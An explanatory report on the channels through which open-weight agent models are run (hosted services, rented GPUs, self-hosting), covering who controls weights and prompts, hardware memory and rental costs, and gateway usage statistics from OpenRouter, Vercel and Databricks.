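# Where open-weight agent models run: hosted services and self-hosting

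## The ways to run an open-weight model, and who controls each

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and a suitable machine can run the model without going through the company that made it. The developer may still keep the training data, source code and training methods private, and some licences restrict commercial use (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Gillin puts the range of sizes at under one billion to nearly three trillion parameters. The smallest models fit on a phone, while the largest need a data centre's processors.

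Because people can freely share copies of an open-weight model, no single company knows everywhere it runs. This leaves open what share of use goes through regulable providers and how long people keep using superseded versions, both of which depend on whose computers run the model. Regulable providers are identifiable companies within a government's legal reach, which the government could require to identify customers, report use or stop serving a model. A superseded version is one for which the developer has released a newer replacement. Even if the developer stops running the old version on its own computers, it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

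### One bug fix, many requests

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and most providers bill by the token. An agent model is one that its developer trained to carry out tasks over many steps by making tool calls. A tool call is a request in the model's output for software to perform an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and return the result.

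Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug. A program on the engineer's laptop sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a search through the code. The program runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains. The loop repeats until the model decides the task is complete.

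*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such repair, to the astronomy library astropy, over 31 rounds. The agent planned in round 1, read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault in round 10, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and summarised the fix in round 31. The model in that trace was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is closed, but the researchers also ran the open-weight models Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder through the same agent software, which resent the history in the same way.

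The resending adds up quickly. If a conversation starts at *c* tokens and grows by *a* tokens a round, the model reads *Nc* + *aN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens over *N* rounds. As an invented but modest example, suppose a conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a round. The thirty-first call then carries 65,000 tokens, and all 31 calls total about 1.1 million. Doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the total. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's coding task used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one engineer with an agent can use more tokens than a large crowd of people chatting.

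Most of what the agent sends is the engineer's own material. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that file-reading operations accounted for 76.1% of a small coding agent's tokens. The tools still run on the laptop, but whoever runs the model repeatedly receives much of the engineer's source code, along with every command the model proposes.

### Six places the request can go

The engineer's program mainly needs an address to send the conversation to. Six kinds of machine can run the model at that address, and they differ in who controls what.

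| Channel | Who holds the running copy of the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who knows which model is running | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party host | The host | The host | The host; the customer takes its word | The host |
| Large cloud's catalogue | The cloud company | The cloud company's systems, and its staff in limited cases | The cloud company | The cloud company |
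| Rented GPU | The customer, on the rental company's machine | The customer; normally not the rental company | The customer, and the rental company if it analyses its logs | The customer, or the rental company by cutting off the machine |
| Company's own servers | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Personal device | The user | The user | The user | The user |

The company that trained a model can also run it for customers through its own service. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sells access to them this way. Moonshot receives the prompts and can withdraw an old version from the service whenever it chooses.

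Third-party hosts such as Fireworks, Together and DeepInfra run open-weight models trained by others, and sell access by the token or the hour. Prompts go to the host, and the model's developer need never see them. The host's own policy determines what it does with them. DigitalOcean, for example, promises not to train on what customers send to the models it hosts, or to share it with others for training. Customers also rely on the host to tell them which version of a model they are getting. Hosts may quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. This saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. An older edition of OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lists formats from 4 to 32 bits, so two hosts can sell noticeably different versions of a model under the same name.

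The large cloud providers offer open-weight models alongside closed ones in catalogues such as Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs each Bedrock model in accounts that the model's developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS itself may store suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but it exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS can suspend a customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the terms or does not answer AWS's questions.

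With a rented GPU, the customer installs and runs the model on a processor in somebody else's data centre. The rental company supplies the hardware but doesn't run the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that such companies already store technical data for billing, and that with further techniques they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running inference at scale. The paper focuses on the biggest AI developers, though, rather than customers renting a handful of GPUs, and billing data alone would not identify the model. Daniels (2026), in *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative*, reports that Runpod, a rental company, built internal systems to classify which models its customers use and ran an AI analysis over its production logs. How many of its competitors do the same is unknown.

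A company that rents out computing power can shut down an open-weight model on its own machines, but the customer can then install the same files somewhere else. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) suggests that such companies may share with developers the ability to remove a model from use entirely. That is too strong for open-weight models, though it sounds right for closed models, since few places hold their weights.

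When an organisation owns the machines, no outside party is in this position. Stanford gives its researchers instructions for running Ollama, a program that downloads and serves open-weight models, on the university's computing cluster, Sherlock, and for connecting coding agents to it. The university could end the job, and a government that wanted it ended would have to approach the university. On a personal device, there is no such intermediary. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* says that the company behind the program has no access to prompts or responses that users process locally, although it may collect limited data such as the app's version and the number of requests. Memory and cost limit how many models can run this way.

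Whoever controls the running copy also decides when to upgrade. In the first three rows of the table, the operator can retire a version even if the customer objects, while in the last three the customer can keep using an old version for as long as the machine lasts or they keep paying the rent.

### Why "hosted" and "self-hosted" blur

Self-hosting means running a model oneself, on owned or rented machines. Much of the confusion about the term comes from rented machines. Google Cloud, for example, uses "self-deployed" for models that customers run inside their own project and private network on Google's infrastructure. The customer controls the deployment, but Google owns the computers. Google's catalogue may also offer the same open model as a managed service, and Google Cloud tells customers to distinguish the two by looking for "API Service" in the name. Saying that a company "runs Llama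 on Google" could therefore mean either arrangement.

A vendor's software can also run inside the customer's cloud account. Poolside, which sells coding agents, documents such deployments on Amazon's cloud. Newer deployments run models on GPUs within the installation or use an outside service. Older ones send inference requests to Amazon Bedrock over a private connection, with encryption keys that the customer manages. In the older setup, the customer owns the account, Poolside owns the agent software, and Amazon owns the machines and the model service, so it can fairly be called either "self-hosted" or "hosted".

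It can also be unclear where a model runs when the user starts it from a local program. Ollama became known for running models on people's own computers, but in September 2025 it added models that run on its servers. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) shows that the user types the same command, with "cloud" in the model's name, and that the remote model appears in the same list as the downloaded ones. datawookie's blog post *Ollama Cloud* (2026) describes a model of 120 billion parameters, far too big for the blogger's computer, answering an ordinary local command because it was running remotely. Ollama lets users disable the cloud features, and warns that it may retire cloud models as newer ones appear. An installed copy of Ollama therefore doesn't prove to someone studying use that a model runs locally, or that the user can keep an old version of it.

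A gateway adds a further layer by passing requests on to many hosts and developers and keeping records of the traffic. The gateway OpenRouter describes its method in *Provider Routing*. By default it picks a host at random, favouring those with better real prices, speed and reliability. If a request fails, OpenRouter tries another host. Later requests in a conversation stay with one host while its prompt cache is warm, meaning that the host still holds its earlier processing of the same text and can reuse it instead of repeating the work. An agent's program can make this more stable by labelling all its requests as one session. According to OpenRouter's *Prompt caching*, the session then stays with one host from the first successful request, whereas without the label this happens only after OpenRouter detects a cache hit.

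So the 31 calls of the astropy repair could begin with one host and finish with another, sending parts of the same source code to two companies, while the engineer sees one model name throughout. The two companies may be in different countries, though customers on OpenRouter's business plans can confine processing to the EU or the United States. If a government ordered one host to stop serving a model, the main effect under the default settings would be that OpenRouter sent the traffic to the remaining hosts.

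Users sometimes do not know that a product is built on an open-weight model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 under its own brand. The launch did not mention that the model had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, as reported in eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised partnership and said that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks' platform for training and inference. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same open weights, according to *Cursor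 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Composer 2 is derived from an open-weight model but is not one itself, because Cursor sells it only through its own product. A survey that asked Cursor's users which open models they use would probably miss it. Respondents are often unsure which models they use even in simpler cases. The channel is also hard to classify, because a Chinese developer made the base model, one American company supplied the platform and another put its name on the product.

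Many firms also use several of these channels at once. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, half of whom used open and closed models together. This is better evidence of mixing models than of mixing channels, but the two tend to go together because developers usually reach a closed model through someone else's service. A single agent can also use more than one channel. *Provider Routing*, part of the manual for Nous Research's Hermes agent, explains how to rank the hosts behind OpenRouter and, separately, how to switch to an entirely different provider when the main model fails.

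### One deployment, two labels

If a company rents eight GPUs from Runpod and installs Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, the deployment can fall into two categories. Runpod (2026), in the press release for its usage report, calls Qwen on its platform a "self-hosted" model because the customer installed it. *Deployment Corrections* classifies deployments by who owns the hardware, and would place this one among those on cloud providers' clusters, which it considers the majority of all AI deployments. Both classifications are valid, but adding the two categories together would count the company twice.

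The same confusion affects a widely repeated statistic. *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), by Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, found self-hosted AI models in at least 63% of organisations and self-hosted AI software in at least 90%. Wiz got these figures from an inventory of cloud environments, so the models it found were on cloud machines. Of the organisations with such models, 68% had received at least some of them bundled inside other companies' software, and 18% had only bundled models, so a firm may self-host a model without realising it. The trade site IT-Branschen reported the 90% as software hosted "on-premises", meaning in the companies' own buildings, although Wiz had surveyed cloud environments. Wiz's own web page promoting the report gives 90% as the figure for self-hosted models, but the report gives 63%.

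A third kind of record, OpenRouter's data, would omit the company with the eight GPUs. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that these data cover only models offered through OpenRouter's managed service and miss local and self-hosted deployments. The difference between the labels matters in practice for regulation. Runpod is an intermediary between a government and the user, since it bills the customer and can turn off the machines. Someone who reads "self-hosted" as "on the company's own premises" will conclude that there is no such provider.

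## Hardware and cost: which models people can run themselves

Running an open-weight model takes a machine with enough memory to hold it. Simple arithmetic gives the memory needed and the cost. These calculations can rule out some ways of running a model, such as putting a trillion-parameter model on a phone, but they can't show which of the feasible ways people choose.

### How much memory a model needs

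To answer at a useful speed, a machine normally keeps the whole model in the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The requirement is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for context

A parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB of memory for its weights, which many laptops have free. A trillion-parameter model needs about 500 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models would need 16 GB and 2,000 GB, which is why people with modest machines rely on quantization.

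A model's files can be larger than its parameter count suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. The files total 1,561 GB, according to Spheron, a GPU rental company. They are larger because Moonshot stores only part of the model at 4 bits and keeps the rest at higher precision, according to *Kimi K3* from SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

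Working memory holds the results of processing the conversation, so the model does not have to reprocess it for every new token. For Kimi K3 on eight GPUs, each GPU needs about 27 KB per token plus a fixed 54 MB per request, according to SGLang. The last call of the invented bug fix in the previous section, with 65,000 tokens, would therefore take about 1.8 GB on each GPU. That is small compared with the weights, but a server running fifty such agents at once would need about 90 GB on each GPU.

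Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In nearly all its layers, a router picks 16 of 896 small networks, called experts, to process each token, so each token uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%. The amount of computation depends on these active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts. The consultancy Lushbinary warns buyers about this in *Self-Host Kimi K2.7 Code*. Kimi K2.7 Code uses only 32 billion parameters per token, which would fit in 16 GB at 4 bits, but it has a trillion in total and needs roughly 500 GB.

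### Does Kimi K3 need 64 GPUs?

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, but people have run the model on far fewer. NeuronFeed, a news site, summarised what seems to be an earlier edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and its summary overstates the minimum as eight servers of eight GPUs each.

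The developers of vLLM, another program for serving models, recommend eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest setup for Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), they add that the model barely fits on one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s. AMD validated the eight-MI355X setup but did not aim for peak performance. vLLM's installation recipes, *Kimi-K3* (2026), include a configuration for two servers with eight H200s each. For the older H100s, Spheron puts the minimum at 32 GPUs across four servers.

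Rental prices allow a rough comparison of these setups. In October, the transaction price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). In late November, the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

| Setup for Kimi K3 | Rent per hour | Rent per month (730 hours) |
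|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | $87 | $63,000 |
| 32 H100s | $88 | $64,000 |
| 16 B200s | $152 | $111,000 |
| 64 B300s, in line with Moonshot's recommendation | $694 | $507,000 |

Eight GPUs are enough to run the model, but 64 are recommended because a model that barely fits leaves little room for context. Two servers of eight H200s have 2,256 GB in total, and the weights leave about 43 GB free per GPU. If every GPU keeps its own copy of the working memory, as in SGLang's figures, the remaining memory has room for at most two dozen conversations, each the length of the bug fix's last call. vLLM's recipe therefore advises several servers for production traffic.

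The connections between GPUs also matter, because GPUs that share a model have to exchange results at every layer. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 in 192 configurations and found that communication took up 89% of the average run time. According to the rental company Hyperstack, Moonshot's stated reason for the large cluster is that inference becomes more efficient when more GPUs share fast links. So 64 GPUs make sense for a company serving many people, although eight are enough to run the model.

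Heavier quantization lowers the minimum hardware requirement but degrades the model. The hosting company Featherless lists an 861 GB build that fits on one server with eight H200s but has measurable degradation on long chains of reasoning, which is a serious drawback in an agent. The smallest build, at 466 GB or about 1.3 bits per parameter, is the least faithful to the original and still needs four H200s.

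Some large models need less hardware than this. Lambda's *DeepSeek v4* says that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, runs on a single server of eight B200s. That is still data-centre equipment, so most individuals and small firms that use models of this size probably do so through a developer, host, cloud or rental company, all of which a government can at least identify.

Hardware can also keep people on older versions of a model. Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K3, had about a trillion parameters, according to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang. An institute that bought eight H200s for K2.5 has 1,128 GB of memory, too little for the full K3. It can buy or rent more machines, run a degraded build of K3, or keep using K2.5.

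### Why sharing a machine lowers the cost

A GPU has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce each token. With a single user, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. A server with many users can read the weights once and produce a token for each conversation. The extra tokens add little time until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or the working memory runs out.

Mixture-of-experts models need more simultaneous requests to benefit from batching. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) analyzes DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for one token. Different requests use different experts, so the server may have to read nearly all the parameters for a large batch. Each expert then processes only a few tokens unless there are very many requests. A large host can supply that many requests more easily than a single company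 can.

The cost per token falls sharply when many requests share a machine. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system at $0.057 per million tokens with about 9,943 simultaneous requests and $0.989 with about 41. Part of this seventeenfold difference is the price of speed, since each user gets text faster when fewer share the machine.

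Whoever pays for the machine can work out their own cost as follows:

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ millions of tokens actually produced per hour

Suppose a server rents for $20 an hour, a little less than eight H100s at October's price, and produces at most 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour. Because the rent is the same however much the server is used, the cost per token rises as utilisation falls. At 50% utilisation the server produces 18 million tokens an hour at $1.11 per million, and at 5% it produces 1.8 million at $11.11 per million. A host can fill quiet hours with customers in other time zones, but a company whose engineers all stop work at six has nobody to use the server overnight. Company surveys, covered later, give some idea of how idle such GPUs are.

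These figures can't be compared directly with a price list, because providers charge separately for input and output. Moonshot's list prices for Kimi K3 are $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens, and $15 per million output tokens. The invented bug fix reads about 1.1 million tokens over 31 calls, but only about 65,000 of them are new. If the model writes 500 tokens per call and the cache works perfectly, the bill is roughly $0.74, made up of $0.20 for new input, $0.31 for cached input and $0.23 for output.

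Eight B300s rent for about $87 an hour. A company would have to run about 118 such repairs on them every hour, day and night, to break even against Moonshot's service, not counting the wages of anyone who maintains the server. If Moonshot gave no discount for cached text, each repair would cost about $3.49 and the company would need only 25 an hour. Caching discounts therefore make a developer's or host's service much harder to beat on price, especially for agent work, because an agent's program resends the same text many times.

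### What large operators achieve

DeepSeek published the cost of serving its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. The models ran on an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost $87,072. The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Dividing the cost by all 776 billion tokens gives about $0.11 per million.

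At R1's list prices, those tokens would have brought in $562,027. The 545% figure is the theoretical profit divided by the cost. As a share of revenue, the profit would be about 85%. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. The cost figure is also lower because DeepSeek moved machines to research and training at night, when demand fell, and the average counts only the servers in use for inference. A company that owns a server for one agent may have no other use for it.

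Outsiders soon came close to this performance. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system on 96 H100s that produced 22,300 output tokens a second per server. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. That matches a rent of $2 per GPU-hour only if the servers always run at full speed.

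More recent figures come from benchmarks, not a company's operations. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second per GPU on a chat workload, at $0.30 per million tokens of input and output combined. By the formula above, this implies a GPU cost of about $1.73 an hour, which SemiAnalysis bases on the prices that the biggest cloud companies pay. At November's rental price of $9.52 an hour, the same performance would cost about $1.65 per million tokens. On an agentic coding workload, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports $0.009 per million, probably in large part because much of an agent's input is already in the cache. That figure also assumes a very large cloud company's ownership costs. A small self-hoster can install the same free software but can't get the same hardware prices or as many users.

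### What fits on a gaming card

Many people already own a machine that can run a small model, so the economics are different from those of large models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one top gaming GPU matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its example was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500 at the time. About 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each would fill that memory, leaving no room for context.

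In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, a 31-billion-parameter model released in late July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Less than eight months earlier, OpenAI's o1 had scored 52. But GPT-5 came out the week after the Qwen model and scored 69.

Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The comparison is more doubtful still for agents, because much of it rests on exam-style questions and people's preferences between chat answers. Those are poor tests of whether a model can keep a repair on track for 31 rounds.

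Mozilla's September 2026 edition has newer figures, in index points rather than months. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best on one GPU scored 23 below. The 23-point gap doesn't show that the gap has grown from the 16 points between Qwen3 and GPT-5, because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index and Mozilla's single GPU need not be a gaming card. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the performance lost by running a model at home therefore seems to come from the size of the machine rather than from using an open model.

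Ahmad Osman, who works on local AI, is optimistic that small machines will catch up. In his 2026 conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, he forecast that in roughly 18 months a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model. Even if he is right, owners of such cards would wait longer than the 6 to 12 months in Epoch AI's estimate. Phones and most laptops have even less memory, and a later section covers the agents that run on them.

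### Reasons to self-host anyway

Many of the reasons people give for choosing open-weight models have little to do with self-hosting. The head of the software company Kong told Axios in July 2026 that use of such models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Customers can also get the lower price from a third-party host, usually without paying for idle hardware.

Privacy is a better reason than cost to run a model yourself. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and the ability to inspect and modify models among the motives for adopting open ones. Some organisations may forbid the code and documents that an agent sends to the model from leaving their buildings, which makes the price of a hosted service irrelevant to them. Others may be satisfied with a contract like those of AWS and DigitalOcean, or with a rented GPU.

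Self-hosting can be cheaper when the load is steady. A company with a long backlog of documents or code to process can run its agent through the night and keep the server near full capacity. This works best with a model that fits on one or two GPUs, because they need far less work to stay busy than eight B300s do.

Customization is a weaker reason to self-host than it first appears. A company can train open weights on its own data, which it can do with a closed model only if the developer offers that service. But it doesn't have to run the customized model on its own machines, as Cursor's use of Fireworks for Composer 2 shows.

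Self-hosting also protects a company from its supplier's decisions. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. Someone running DeepSeek's weights on their own server would have paid no more than before. But a hosted customer could have moved to another company offering the same weights, so much of this protection comes from the weights being open. Renting GPUs also carries a price risk, as the B200's rental rate rose 4.7% in one week in November.

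Another host cannot guarantee that a particular version will remain available. Continued availability may matter more than the cost of tokens to a company that has spent months testing an agent on one version and would have to repeat the work for the next.

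## Gateway records: OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks

Gateways log the requests they pass on, so their records are evidence of what people actually choose, while prices and memory limits only narrow down where a model could run. OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks, all American companies, publish figures from these logs. Open-weight models took a much larger share of tokens on all three gateways in 2026. The latest figures range from about 31% to over 70%, largely because the companies serve different customers and define the share differently.

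### The study of 100 trillion tokens

Staff at OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Most of the results cover November 2024 to November 2025. OpenRouter offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers at the time.

The authors worked from metadata and never saw a prompt or an answer. For each request, the metadata included the time, the model, the host, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the request used tool-calling features. To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses and gave the authors only the resulting categories.

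A model counted as open if its weights were public, no matter who ran it. A request for DeepSeek V3 was therefore open traffic whether it went to DeepSeek's own service or an American host. User locations came from account billing addresses, which are a reasonable guide to where customers are, though a multinational that pays from one office appears to be in one country. Billing addresses don't show where the computers running the models were.

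Over the whole period, closed models from outside China averaged 70% of tokens, open models from outside China 13.7%, and Chinese open models 13.0%. The Chinese open models' share rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. By late 2025, open models had about a third of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues also ranked developers by how many tokens their open models had processed.

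| Developer | Tokens processed by its open models, Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 (trillions) | Share of these ten developers' tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 43% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.6 | 17% |
| Meta (Llama) | 4.0 | 12% |
| Mistral AI | 2.9 | 9% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 5% |
| MiniMax | 1.3 | 4% |
| Z.ai | 1.2 | 3% |
| TNG | 1.1 | 3% |
| Moonshot AI | 0.9 | 3% |
| Google | 0.8 | 2% |

But DeepSeek's lead was shrinking, and by the end of the period no single open model consistently had more than about a quarter of open traffic. Open models kept their gains after the weeks in which they were released, and the paper interpreted this as a sign of real production use. It concluded that the market had a lasting split, with closed models used for the most demanding work and open ones used where cost or customization mattered more, and it put the "equilibrium" share for open models at roughly 30%.

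### How 2026 overtook the equilibrium

Tunguz, a venture investor who blogs about AI markets, calculated that open models had 69.1% of tokens in a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's rankings. Tunguz counted only the models that the rankings name.

Total traffic grew even faster than the open share. OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of late November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A week later, a single DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 100 trillion tokens, according to Liu's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026). That is about as many tokens as in the entire dataset used by Aubakirova and colleagues.

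OpenRouter updates its rankings weekly, and news reports about them usually compare Chinese with American models. The table adds earlier figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). The latest week's figures come from Liu's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). The last column is the total minus the Chinese and American figures.

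| Week ending (2026) | All tokens (trillions) | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44 (35%) |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66 (39%) |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 80 (38%) |
| 29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 | 68 (27%) |
| 6 December | 235 | 135.4 | 21.3 | 78 (33%) |

The figures in the last column are large because the national totals leave out most models. The totals cover only the nine most-used models for the week to 22 November and the top ten for the following two weeks. A headline comparing 111 trillion tokens processed by Chinese models with 19 trillion by American ones would therefore cover only nine of several hundred models.

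The cut-off can also create false trends. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reported that American usage fell 27% in the week to 29 November, to 13.94 trillion tokens. Liu, using the same rankings, reported a fall of 5%, to 18.27 trillion. EconoTimes evidently counted only nine models, since its figure is exactly the sum of the two American models that Liu ranked fifth and sixth, and omits a third, ranked tenth, with 4.33 trillion tokens.

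### Which of the top nine are open

Chinese models and open-weight models overlap heavily but are not the same group. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (65.1 trillion tokens), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (15.4), Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash (12.2), Tencent's Hy4 Flash (10.2), MiniMax M3.1 Flash (4.29) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (4.07), according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026). The three American models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026).

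The Databricks AI Index classifies V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash as open-weight. V4.1 Flash 1017 appears to be an October update of the same DeepSeek model. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, so one of the three "American" entries is also open-weight. Nemotron processed about 3.9 trillion tokens, judging by the changes Liu reported for the other two American models a week later. These four models together processed about 97 trillion tokens, or 46% of OpenRouter's traffic.

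The models from Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot are less certain to be open. All three companies have published weights before, but a developer can release one model and keep the next closed. If all three models are open, the figure rises to 55%. The closed models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 together had about 15 trillion tokens, or 7%.

The remaining 38% of traffic went to models outside the top nine, and many of those are closed. Google had no model in the top nine that week, yet Liu reports that its models received 17.6% of all requests in the week to 6 December. If the DeepSeek update is open, open models had at least 46% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, and probably a good deal more. Tunguz's 69.1% is plausible for the same period but doesn't follow from the weekly reports.

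### Vercel's index

Vercel hosts websites and web applications, and its AI Gateway connects those applications to models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers seven months of traffic, up to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams, which mostly build products for other people. In April, consumer applications used 63% of the gateway's tokens. Personal assistants alone used 40%, and the people using them probably didn't choose the model.

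Vercel's figures for open models rose quickly over the summer. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

| Month (2026) | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of their tokens relative to all others |
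|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | under one third |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about one tenth |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about one sixth |
| August | 56% | 14% | about one eighth |

On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70% for the first time, probably on September's figures.

Vercel's open-weight shares of 29% for June and 36% for July count only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves. Vercel did not count requests for Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss as open, or requests for Kimi K3 that a third-party host answered. It calls this method conservative, and the true shares must have been higher.

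The definition may have changed since then. Kitson's article gives April's share as 13%, but Vercel's earlier reports gave 11%, so Vercel must have revised the series. If it now counts more models, the new method explains part of the 20-point jump between July and August, but a revision of about two points would explain only a small part.

In June, open models had 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running one in production. Vercel's customer figure included every open model, whoever served it, so the narrower definition can't explain the difference. A minority of heavy users must have produced much of the open-model traffic.

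Heavy users can also move quickly, since switching models on the gateway takes a one-line change. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Vercel found that most of this shift was in consumer-facing work. A few popular applications changing their default model could account for it, so it isn't evidence of millions of separate decisions to prefer DeepSeek.

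### Databricks' index

Databricks sells data-analysis software to companies, and its customers send requests to models through its Unity Gateway service. Open models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The data cover more than 10,000 organisations.

Databricks counts models by name, and its open category includes GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma. Its comparison of open and closed models covers only models that Databricks hosts, so it excludes, for example, traffic that a company sends through the gateway to Claude on Anthropic's own service. Traffic to outside services probably goes mostly to closed models, in which case the open share of all gateway traffic is below 30.9%.

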